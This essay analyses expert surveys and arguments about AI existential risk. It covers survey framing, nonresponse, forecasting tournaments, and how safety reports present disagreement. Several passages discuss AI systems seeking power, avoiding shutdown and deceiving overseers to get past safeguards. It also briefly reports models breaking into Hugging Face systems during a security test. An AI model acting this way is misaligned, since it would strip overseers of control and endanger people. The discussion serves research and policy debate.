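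These answers are three years old and predate most of the progress that alarmed people in 2026, so they are best treated as a record of what researchers thought in the first year after ChatGPT. No newer survey seems to have replaced them. As late as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used them as the benchmark for researchers' views when comparing people with 241 language models. The models' answers are no substitute for a new survey, since they probably reflect the published polls.

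The wording of the question changed the result even within the survey. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a narrower question, about the chance that humans' inability to control future AI systems would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and can't be more probable than all of them together. Naming a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

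Critics also objected to the survey's design. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich criticised the framing of the questions, and one participant regretted taking part. The magazine also noted the survey's funding links. O'Donovan and colleagues complained that Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. In October 2025, AI Impacts published answers to questions about its methods.

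The complaint about framing has force, because a blank box for a percentage prompts people who have never thought about the matter to give a number, and a small round one like 5% is easy to pick. The complaint about the organisation is weaker, because a funder's interests can influence which questions appear, but respondents still choose the answers. UCL's approach is also slanted, because asking for a single top worry leaves out nearly everyone who takes extinction seriously but ranks something else higher, and the team presented the result as a correction to AI safety's priorities. The survey that asks for a percentage probably draws out more stated concern about extinction than researchers feel day to day, and UCL's probably draws out less.

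### What a median of 5% means

The 2023 median was a 5% chance that AI will end human control of the future. Both sides have misread it, one as a prediction of doom and the other as a dismissal of the risk. Someone who gives that estimate thinks humans are 19 times as likely to keep control as to lose it, but hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

The median is also not necessarily what a typical researcher believes, because it only marks the middle of the answers. Suppose that out of 100 people, 49 say 0%, two say 5% and 49 say 50%. The median is 5%, although only two people hold that view. The real answers were less extreme than this, but they were still widely spread. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27.4% to bring the overall mean up to 16.2%.

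An article from Common Dreams reported that mean as "the one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns". One in six is the mean answer, but the median researcher gave less than a third of that. A fairly small number of very worried respondents could have raised the mean a lot. Quoting the median as though everyone clustered around it is also a mistake. According to Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Readers need both the mean and the median, and preferably the whole distribution.

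The answers had no time frame, so readers also can't turn the 5% into a yearly risk or compare it directly with the estimates for the next decade that people gave during the warnings of September 2026.

How alarming a 5% chance should be is a separate question from what the survey found. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm. Most people would agree if they believed the number. Someone who thinks the researchers were guessing can agree that a real 5% chance would justify extreme alarm, but deny that the survey justifies it.

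### Specialists and forecasters

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on questions about the near future. Participants argued in teams for months and had an incentive to change each other's minds, but the two groups ended up hardly any closer. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

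It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned that name by forecasting questions that resolve within months or a few years, and this skill may not carry over to an event with no precedent. Specialists know the technology better, but some chose the field because they feared it could lead to extinction. The tournament is useful mainly because it shows that a lack of contact between the groups doesn't explain the gap, since they heard each other's arguments and remained unpersuaded.

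The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of specialists and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panellists' estimates for a world in which AI improves slowly and one in which it improves rapidly. The specialists' estimate of the probability of a deadly AI catastrophe was five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one. In the rapid world, they attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would reach the panel's threshold of killing 10% of the world's population, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

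The same panel has underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median specialist expected the best score on a test of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. The institute cautioned that later sets might be harder, but it thought the specialists were substantially underestimating progress. If they think rapid progress is five times as dangerous as slow progress, they should raise their overall estimates of risk when progress is faster than they expected. The higher estimates could still be wrong, because the fivefold increase is itself a judgement.

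Small changes in a question can produce very different estimates, even from careful forecasters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* criticised the institute for presenting answers about future AI scenarios as plain probabilities. The panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, and the institute corrected its wording. The critique also cites a survey the institute published in 2023, in which a change of format altered people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of about 750,000. That factor would turn 5% into one in 15 million, a far larger change than the difference between 5% and 10% in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

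### Who counts as an expert

Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which experts to ask. Every group described so far has some claim to expertise, but in different subjects. A researcher who has published on recognising objects in photographs understands neural networks but may never have studied how a system might resist being switched off. A safety researcher has studied that, but may know little about how power grids, hospitals or armies would respond to an attack.

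Some surveys therefore include a wider range of experts. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community, conducted by researchers at the university and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their judgements after seeing how the group responded. The experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% for 5 of 24 categories of risk, even if people adopted practical safeguards over the next five years. MIT Sloan described the risks as far above the levels that people normally tolerate from a technology.

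That study's definition of catastrophe includes misuse, so a catastrophe need not involve extinction or loss of control. The respondents were also specialists in AI risk, so the study has some of the same selection problem as the summit poll, although its sample was larger and broader.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported in September that 61% of the national security professionals surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The survey had 111 respondents (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. The respondents are experts on threats and how governments can respond to them,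 but few would claim to know how to align a superintelligence. Their answers also involve a trade-off, so two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can disagree about whether it's tolerable.

No rule for choosing the experts is neutral. Counting only people who study extinction risk raises the estimates, partly because of who enters that field. Including everyone who publishes on AI adds many people whose work gives them no particular insight into the question. It seems better to report the groups separately than to average them, because their differences are informative and an average would depend on how many people from each group the surveyors happened to reach.

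### The people who did not answer

Even a perfect list of experts wouldn't solve the problem of nonresponse. About 85% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not take part, and almost 95% of those the UCL team invited did not finish. A survey of 4,000 people has very little random error, but if the people who reply differ from those who don't, surveying 40,000 in the same way would produce the same distortion.

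A modest difference in willingness to answer a long questionnaire could make a clear minority look like a majority, or the reverse. Suppose 15% of a group reply, and 40% of those who reply put the risk at 10% or more, which is roughly what happened in 2023. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, the share in the whole group is only 6%. If they would all have given 10% or more, it is 91%. Neither extreme is plausible. But if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 25%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 57%.

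Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to reply to their survey and found that most had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could check from public information, but those did not include how worried people already were about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection affected their survey as well, and warn against reading too much into the results. It is unknown whether any self-selection made concern look higher or lower in either survey, since both people who fear AI and people who think the fear is silly may be keen to give their views.

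### How the majority changes

The table shows the main results side by side. Differences between rows reflect who was asked and what they were asked at least as much as any change of opinion over time.

| Who answered | When | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Sandle) | Reported November 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI | Over half in favour |
| Authors of AI papers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | Their greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
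| Authors in leading AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Safety leaders at a summit | February 2026 | Existential risk from AI | Median 25% |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

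A person could consistently hold the majority view in the first three rows by wanting frontier AI to slow down, naming misuse as their greatest worry, and putting the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%. One newspaper could report that this person belongs to a worried majority, and another that they belong to the 97% who don't rank extinction first.

The 2023 answers are the best available direct measure of the high-risk position, but the share of experts who held it depends on what counts as a "substantial" chance. If 5% is substantial, at least half of the respondents held the position. If the threshold is 10%, between 38% and 51% did, depending on the question, without adjusting for people who didn't reply. There is no natural threshold, and moving it from 5% to 10% can change which position has the majority.

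It is harder to count the experts who hold the low-risk position. No majority of experts in 2023 considered the risk negligible, unless a 5% chance of catastrophe counts as negligible. A majority may have considered the risk too speculative to guide policy, but none of these surveys measured that view, and respondents who held it would still have had to give a number.

A better survey would ask the same people the same questions about probability, policy and priority, and follow up with a sample of those who didn't reply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on AI risks and how to address them. It predicts that the survey would currently find "no clear majority", which fits the evidence so far on extinction risk.

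## Whether either end of the debate is a fringe position

A report that balances the high-risk and low-risk positions is falsely balanced only if one has clearly weaker evidence. Some opponents of each position think it does. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes extinction as a question that has moved from the margins into mainstream scientific and policy debate, but a view can become prominent without new evidence. A better test of whether a position is fringe is how well it withstands the arguments against it.

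### Possible, probable and worth acting on

The two ends of the debate agree on more than their public arguments suggest. The 2023 Noema essay defending the low-risk position concedes that extinction by a superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines in detail how extinction might happen, but cautions against confusing such possibilities with established forecasts.

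The easiest claim to support is that extinction is possible, because this needs only a coherent account of how extinction could happen. A claim that the chance is 10%, or one in a million, needs evidence about how likely each part of that account is. A claim that governments should act on the danger now also needs a judgement about what the action would cost and what else they could do with the money.

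People often treat support for one of these claims as support for another. For example, they may wrongly conclude that extinction is impossible because the probabilities are guesswork, or that the chance of extinction is 10% because someone has described a plausible route to it.

### The case against the high-risk position

The argument that the high-risk position is fringe has four premises:

1. Nothing comparable has ever happened.
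2. Extinction would take a long chain of events, and some links in the chain have little evidence behind them.
3. Other harms from AI are happening now and have much better evidence.
4. The probabilities that people attach to extinction are guesses.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no precedent from which to estimate its probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, which forecasters call a reference class. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these contains any information about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from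 a giant asteroid, even though nobody has seen one strike, by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but there is no similar series of small AI extinctions.

The lack of precedent is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of extinction risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Humanity cannot have a record of its own extinction, so requiring precedent would mean dismissing every extinction risk except the few that physics can model.

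The chain of assumptions is a more serious problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a leading version of it, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His first premises are that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act for themselves, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He also assumes that systems with the right aims will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use. His remaining premises are that some of the badly aligned systems will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe.

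The argument has six steps, all of which must hold. If each step has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 53% chance (0.9^6). At 80% per step the result is 26%, and at 50% it is 1.6%. Nobody can measure the steps well enough to choose between these figures. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates also gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty about a step spans several orders of magnitude.

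Thorstad focuses on the steps that rely on instrumental convergence, and thinks its defenders treat support for a weak claim as support for a strong one. It is fairly easy to show that power would help an AI system achieve many goals. It is harder to show that many systems would pursue power, and much harder to show that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

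Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that an agent in a simple model does better under most possible goals by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that counting possible goals reveals little about which goals training will produce. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but that doesn't make a well-raised person likely to harm her.

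Even a successful argument about power would not establish extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live across the world in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt after an unprecedented disaster. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption therefore supports only the early steps in a path to extinction.

Defenders of the high-risk position have good replies to some of this. Carlsmith's chain covers only one route, and others, such as misuse, add to the total risk. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments fail to prove that AI systems will seek catastrophic power, which is different from showing that they won't. Part of his evidence is also weak. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in a conversation is a poor guide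 to how a more capable system will behave when it works for days with access to tools. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026 could presumably have explained why such break-ins are wrong, though what they did fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

In Noema, Blake Richards and his co-authors point to well-documented present harms from AI, such as biased automated decisions and the use of facial recognition to track people. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and should deal with these harms first. This is an argument about priorities, and it would not weaken the evidence for extinction risk.

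It is also unclear whether concern about extinction takes attention away from other harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little evidence that it does. They noted that California's governor had signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, and his co-author Carina Prunkl was a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

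### How unreliable the probabilities are

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic. A forecaster can appeal to past cases, a well-tested model or personal judgement. AI extinction has no past cases and no such model, so forecasters have only their judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to show on the chart.

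A good record of forecasting other things can't settle whether either end of the debate is a fringe position. Narayanan and Kapoor show that such a record doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

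This huge error barely affects the second forecaster's overall score. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in 100 falls below the 1% floor, and the loss on each of those is around 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, the better forecaster's average advantage is therefore about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The number of forecasts needed to detect an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

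Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty and can never recover, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection bias inflates the estimates, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people with a high p(doom) may be more likely to go into forecasting. They conclude that governments should ignore surveys of extinction estimates and should not restrict AI development because of them.

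Narayanan and Kapoor's advice has a weakness, which a reader pointed out in a comment on their essay. If nobody can forecast extinction, nobody can be confident that the risk is small either. Yet they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is another forecast without a reference class. They acknowledge that people may have reasons to underestimate the danger, but they set those aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding what a democratic government may do, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

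They also thought that the superforecasters' numbers deserved the most trust, if any did. Later results have undermined that preference. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions resolved so far. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with how likely people thought extinction was.

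The numbers are unreliable, which weakens precise claims at both ends of the debate, a confident 20% as much as a confident one in a million.

### The case against the low-risk position

The argument that the low-risk position is fringe has three premises:

1. Its supporters relied on limits that AI has since passed.
2. Nobody has a proven way to control systems more capable than people.
3. AI systems have already behaved in dangerous ways that their developers did not intend.

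People who expected slow AI progress have a poor record of predicting its limits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best AI score on a broad test of academic knowledge to rise from 44% to 57.1%. It rose to 67.5%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say will remain beyond AI for long.

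Earlier forecasts expected AI to advance faster than it did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts how the field's pioneers underestimated the difficulty of perception and common sense, and how experts kept predicting that human-level AI was about 15 to 25 years away. Conitzer recalls that academic researchers became wary of predictions after those disappointments. This was a respectable reason for scepticism, but most of the recent surprises have been advances that sceptics did not expect.

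Some of the arguments for low risk apply even to highly capable AI. Richards and his co-authors argue that AI relies on people for chips, electricity and raw materials, so even a superintelligent system would have reason to keep humanity alive until the economy could run entirely without human labour. They thought that was a long way off, partly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. This argument has held up better than their remarks about models failing at simple logic. But the protection would end once AI no longer needed people, and a system with long-term plans could cooperate until then.

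They also argue that people could prevent disaster at several points, by declining to build superintelligence, keeping it away from weapons, or shutting it down. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people have real choices before anyone builds such a system. They doubt that later measures would work, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get round them.

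Even the early checkpoints help only if somebody uses them. Several companies are openly pursuing AI that improves itself, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security holes to stopping AI from sending probes across the universe. Conitzer thought the suggestions differed so much because people were imagining completely different outcomes. An AI safety non-profit organised the event, so the group's scepticism is unsurprising, but its confusion about what would happen is harder to explain by the selection of participants.

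Supporters of the low-risk position can reply that companies must make their systems controllable to sell them, so control methods should improve along with capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and think that people can limit the danger through control without solving alignment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this claim and five of their other claims. Neither side has test results from a system more capable than its overseers, because no such system has been available.

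The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the most direct evidence. Conitzer considers the risk to cybersecurity undeniable after several hacking events, and mentions other failures in leading models that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. He notes that people still disagree about how much to blame the AI and how much to blame the people who gave it instructions and access. The evidence on self-improvement is less direct. When he asked an AI model to train a new language model from scratch, it did so without help, but the new model was not very good.

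This evidence weakens the claim that the risk is negligible much more than the claim that it is too speculative to guide policy. Calling the risk negligible requires confidence about a technology that keeps surprising the people who study it. Someone who considers the risk too speculative can accept every incident and still point out that there is no direct evidence for the later steps to extinction.

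### Disagreement as a sign of an immature science

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the lack of consensus should not reassure people, because experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about what their own machines might do. They think nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe.

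Yudkowsky and Soares admit that an immature science is usually a safe one. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a bomb. They argue that AI is different because companies train systems instead of designing them part by part, and so can make them more powerful without understanding how they work. They compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about first principles.

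This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a divided field means there is nothing to worry about. It helps the high-risk position less than it seems to, because experts in an immature field would disagree whether the danger were real or imaginary. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement does not establish their thesis, but the argument also counts against their confidence. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure of catastrophe if nobody understands these systems well enough to rule it out.

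### Five tests for choosing between experts

People who can't judge the technical arguments can look at who is making them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how an outsider could reasonably trust one expert over another, and suggests looking at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records.

Outsiders who can't check the experts' claims can still notice whether one side keeps answering the other's points without getting an answer back. Neither AI camp wins on this test. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that their opponents dismiss the danger without much counterargument, and Swoboda and colleagues found few rigorous academic defences of the low-risk position. Thorstad has since written a detailed one, and members of the AI Futures Project have debated Narayanan and Kapoor several times. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning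 the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that the test works at all, because a well-prepared lobbyist can easily look better in a debate than a real expert.

**Agreement.** Goldman argues that a second expert who agrees with the first adds support only if that agreement is more likely when the view is true than when it is false. If X and Y both believe hypothesis H, the condition is:

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

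If someone would agree with a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, their agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. A disciple who repeats everything a guru believes would agree with the guru's claim whether it is true or false, so a thousand disciples add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that outsiders often shouldn't decide by counting the experts on each side, but argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption.

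In both AI camps, members' views are not fully independent of one another. Narayanan and Kapoor call the AI safety community an echo chamber, where a high p(doom) can signal membership. Academic researchers who dismiss extinction may also have learned their field's dislike of speculation from the same teachers. The surveys found no clear majority on extinction, so agreement among experts does not favour either side.

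Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the neural network research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio are very worried about AI extinction risk, and LeCun is not. This split is weak evidence because it involves only three people, and they did not win the award for work on extinction risk.

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Money could similarly influence every side of the AI debate. Some critics saw the September warnings as marketing for Anthropic's share sale, though Conitzer wonders whether any company would promote its product by describing how much damage it could do.

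Safety organisations also need the danger to seem real to their donors, and Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million. On the other side, AI companies can save a lot of money if governments decide the risk is too speculative to regulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google, and LeCun runs an AI company. Researchers who study bias or surveillance compete with people who study extinction risk for grants and attention.

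Some people on each side have much less to gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement calling extinction risk a global priority are independent of the industry. Thorstad is a philosopher with no obvious stake in AI sales. A reader can therefore use the test to discount particular people, but not a whole camp.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the most useful test, because outsiders can check a prediction once its date arrives. Only an astronomer can work out when there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomer was right.

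The worried camp has predicted AI capabilities fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the predictions of 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from highly capable AI. The group's median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their predictions of AI's effects on the world were less accurate. They expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, and they overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three.

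In the 2022 tournament, specialists were more worried about extinction than superforecasters and less surprised by AI progress. The specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened on four AI tests, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But there is no decisive test for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check a correct prediction, and survival would not refute someone who had put the risk at 10%.

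Levy thinks outsiders can't use Goldman's tests properly, because even judging whether two scientists are independent takes expertise in their field. This is a serious problem for a minister choosing between Hinton and LeCun. A scientific assessment partly avoids it by giving the job to people who can examine the arguments themselves, although they belong to the divided field and have their own interests.

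### Why the climate comparison fails

The view that humans are not warming the climate is the standard example of a fringe position. Thermometers, satellites and ocean measurements all show warming. Laboratory experiments show that carbon dioxide traps heat, and the mix of carbon isotopes in the air shows that much of the increase in carbon dioxide came from fossil fuels. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not.

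These lines of evidence support the same conclusion in different ways, so an error in one would leave most of the support intact. Suppose there are five independent lines, each three times as likely to be observed if humans are causing the warming as if they are not. Together they multiply the odds that humans are causing it by 3^5, or 243. If one turns out to be worthless, the other four still multiply the odds by 81.

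The argument that AI will cause human extinction depends on a series of steps that must all hold. If there are six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 26%. If one of them is only 10% likely, the chance falls to about 3%. Evidence that AI can break into computer systems strengthens one step but gives little support to the others. The later steps concern systems that nobody has built, so the evidence for them comes from theory and from much weaker models.

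The low-risk position doesn't have converging evidence either. Its supporters can list several barriers that might each prevent extinction, such as people noticing the danger, refusing the system access to weapons or switching it off. But a system that could deceive its overseers might get past all of them, so they can't count as independent protections.

In a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, don't always agree on what to expect or how to interpret the existing science. He thought climate tipping points were a better analogy. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate might change abruptly, and there is too little past evidence to be sure that a given change will happen. Scientists can disagree widely about tipping points without anyone being a denier.

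Neither the high-risk nor the low-risk position is fringe by the standard that makes climate denial fringe. Somebody who denies that humans are warming the planet contradicts a large number of measurements, but no measurement contradicts an extinction risk of 15%, or of 0.1%. Extreme views are much harder to defend, because anyone who considers extinction impossible, or who puts its probability at 99.99% as Roman Yampolskiy has, claims to know far more than the evidence can support. The high-risk and low-risk positions could each deserve a wide range of weights, so it would be hard to show false balance in a report merely because it takes both seriously.

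### Acting without a reliable probability

Bengio thinks policymakers should pay attention to signs of a catastrophic risk even without proof. Thorstad wants the argument for the risk to be strong enough to justify the policies based on it. They could agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about how much of it policymakers need.

The size of the probability matters a lot if governments weigh costs against benefits in the usual way. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Both would justify spending money on prevention, but only the larger figure comes close to justifying a halt to a technology that might also save millions of lives. Some people also count the loss of every future generation, which makes even a tiny probability outweigh everything else. Richards and his co-authors compare this to Pascal's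 wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They are right that governments don't set priorities this way, but a 5% or 10% risk is far too large for the comparison to apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The reader who replied to them added that policies should also help if the risk turned out to be high. Some measures meet both requirements. Fixing security holes in hospitals and power grids protects them from criminals whether or not AI ever threatens humanity, and Conitzer's working group listed this among its simplest conditions. Stopping the development of the most capable systems does not meet both, because it would sacrifice a great deal if the risk is low, even though it might be the only adequate response if the risk is high.

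## How the AI reports present the disagreement

Neither the high-risk nor the low-risk position is a fringe view, so any false balance in the AI reports must come from how the reports describe the two positions. To test for it, this section applies the same five questions to the interim Safety Report of May 2024, the Safety Report of February 2026, and the UN Panel's Preliminary Report of July 2026.

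1. Do the authors name the competing positions?
2. Do they tell readers how many experts hold each one, or admit that nobody knows?
3. Do they give the evidence for and against each?
4. Do they separate the claim that a catastrophe is possible from the claim that it is likely?
5. Do they explain what would change their judgement?

Poor answers don't prove false balance. Readers who get no numbers may well guess that "some experts" and "others" are similar in number, but that guess could be right. Authors who never mention a disagreement can't make its sides look more evenly matched than they are, but they may give a false impression of consensus.

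### The interim report of 2024

The interim report, published by the UK government, sorted experts on loss of control into three groups. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others counted it among "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". Naming this middle group was useful because many people think a catastrophe is improbable and still want governments to prepare for it.

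The writers did not say how large the groups were. The only figure in their discussion is the "several hundred" researchers who had signed a statement calling extinction risk a global priority, and they pointed out that the statement did not refer explicitly to loss of control. Grace and colleagues had surveyed thousands of researchers the previous October, but the discussion contains no survey results. The writers explained that expert opinion could offer guidance while research was scarce but could not replace research. That is a good reason not to settle the question by majority opinion, but they should still have given readers some idea of how the field divides.

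A minister could not learn from the interim report how AI researchers viewed an extreme forecast about human survival. Yet a few pages later, the report stated that economists regarded an extreme forecast about employment, a dramatic fall in the demand for labour, as "relatively fringe".

The writers handled the evidence much better. They described the mathematical arguments that many AI agents would gather resources and avoid being switched off, and gave the main objection, that most of this work assumes a randomly chosen goal. They also cited philosophers who doubt that all of these behaviours follow from a random goal, and they judged the support from more realistic studies to be weak. On whether control would get harder, they reported that more capable systems find more ways to satisfy an objective without doing what their designers wanted, but that better training had made some recent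 systems easier to control.

The interim report also distinguishes possibility from likelihood. It says that even an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost unstoppably without bringing down the internet. It calls the catastrophic scenarios hypothetical and their likelihood "highly contentious".

The AI reports only partly explain what would change the assessment. They describe the disagreement as hard to resolve because there is no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control. They identify two underlying questions: whether sufficiently capable agents will arrive in the medium term, and whether safety measures will be ready in time. They do not describe any result that should make a reader more or less worried.

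The shorter versions left out much of this detail. The executive summary mentioned that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate, but it omitted the three positions. On the web page that promised to highlight dissent, the UK government said only that experts had "different views" on the risk.

### Three positions become two

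Bengio had promised that the next edition would be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the three positions and put them in the executive summary, where busy readers would see them. The summary also improved on the interim report by limiting the question to the next several years. The middle group now saw the risk as "modest-likelihood" instead of low-likelihood.

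A year later only two positions remained. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on how likely loss of control is "varies greatly". One group dismisses the scenarios as implausible, and the other thinks them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". There is no longer a separate category for experts who consider loss of control likely, so someone who puts the chance at 60% is now grouped with someone who puts it at 2% and worries only because the stakes are so high.

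The two remaining positions also concern slightly different questions, since "implausible" is a judgement about probability and "merit attention" is partly a judgement about priorities. Neither covers the view that the probability is too speculative to guide policy, because someone can hold that view without thinking loss of control implausible. The omission is odd because Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have defended this view at length, and Kapoor belonged to the writing group while Narayanan was a senior adviser.

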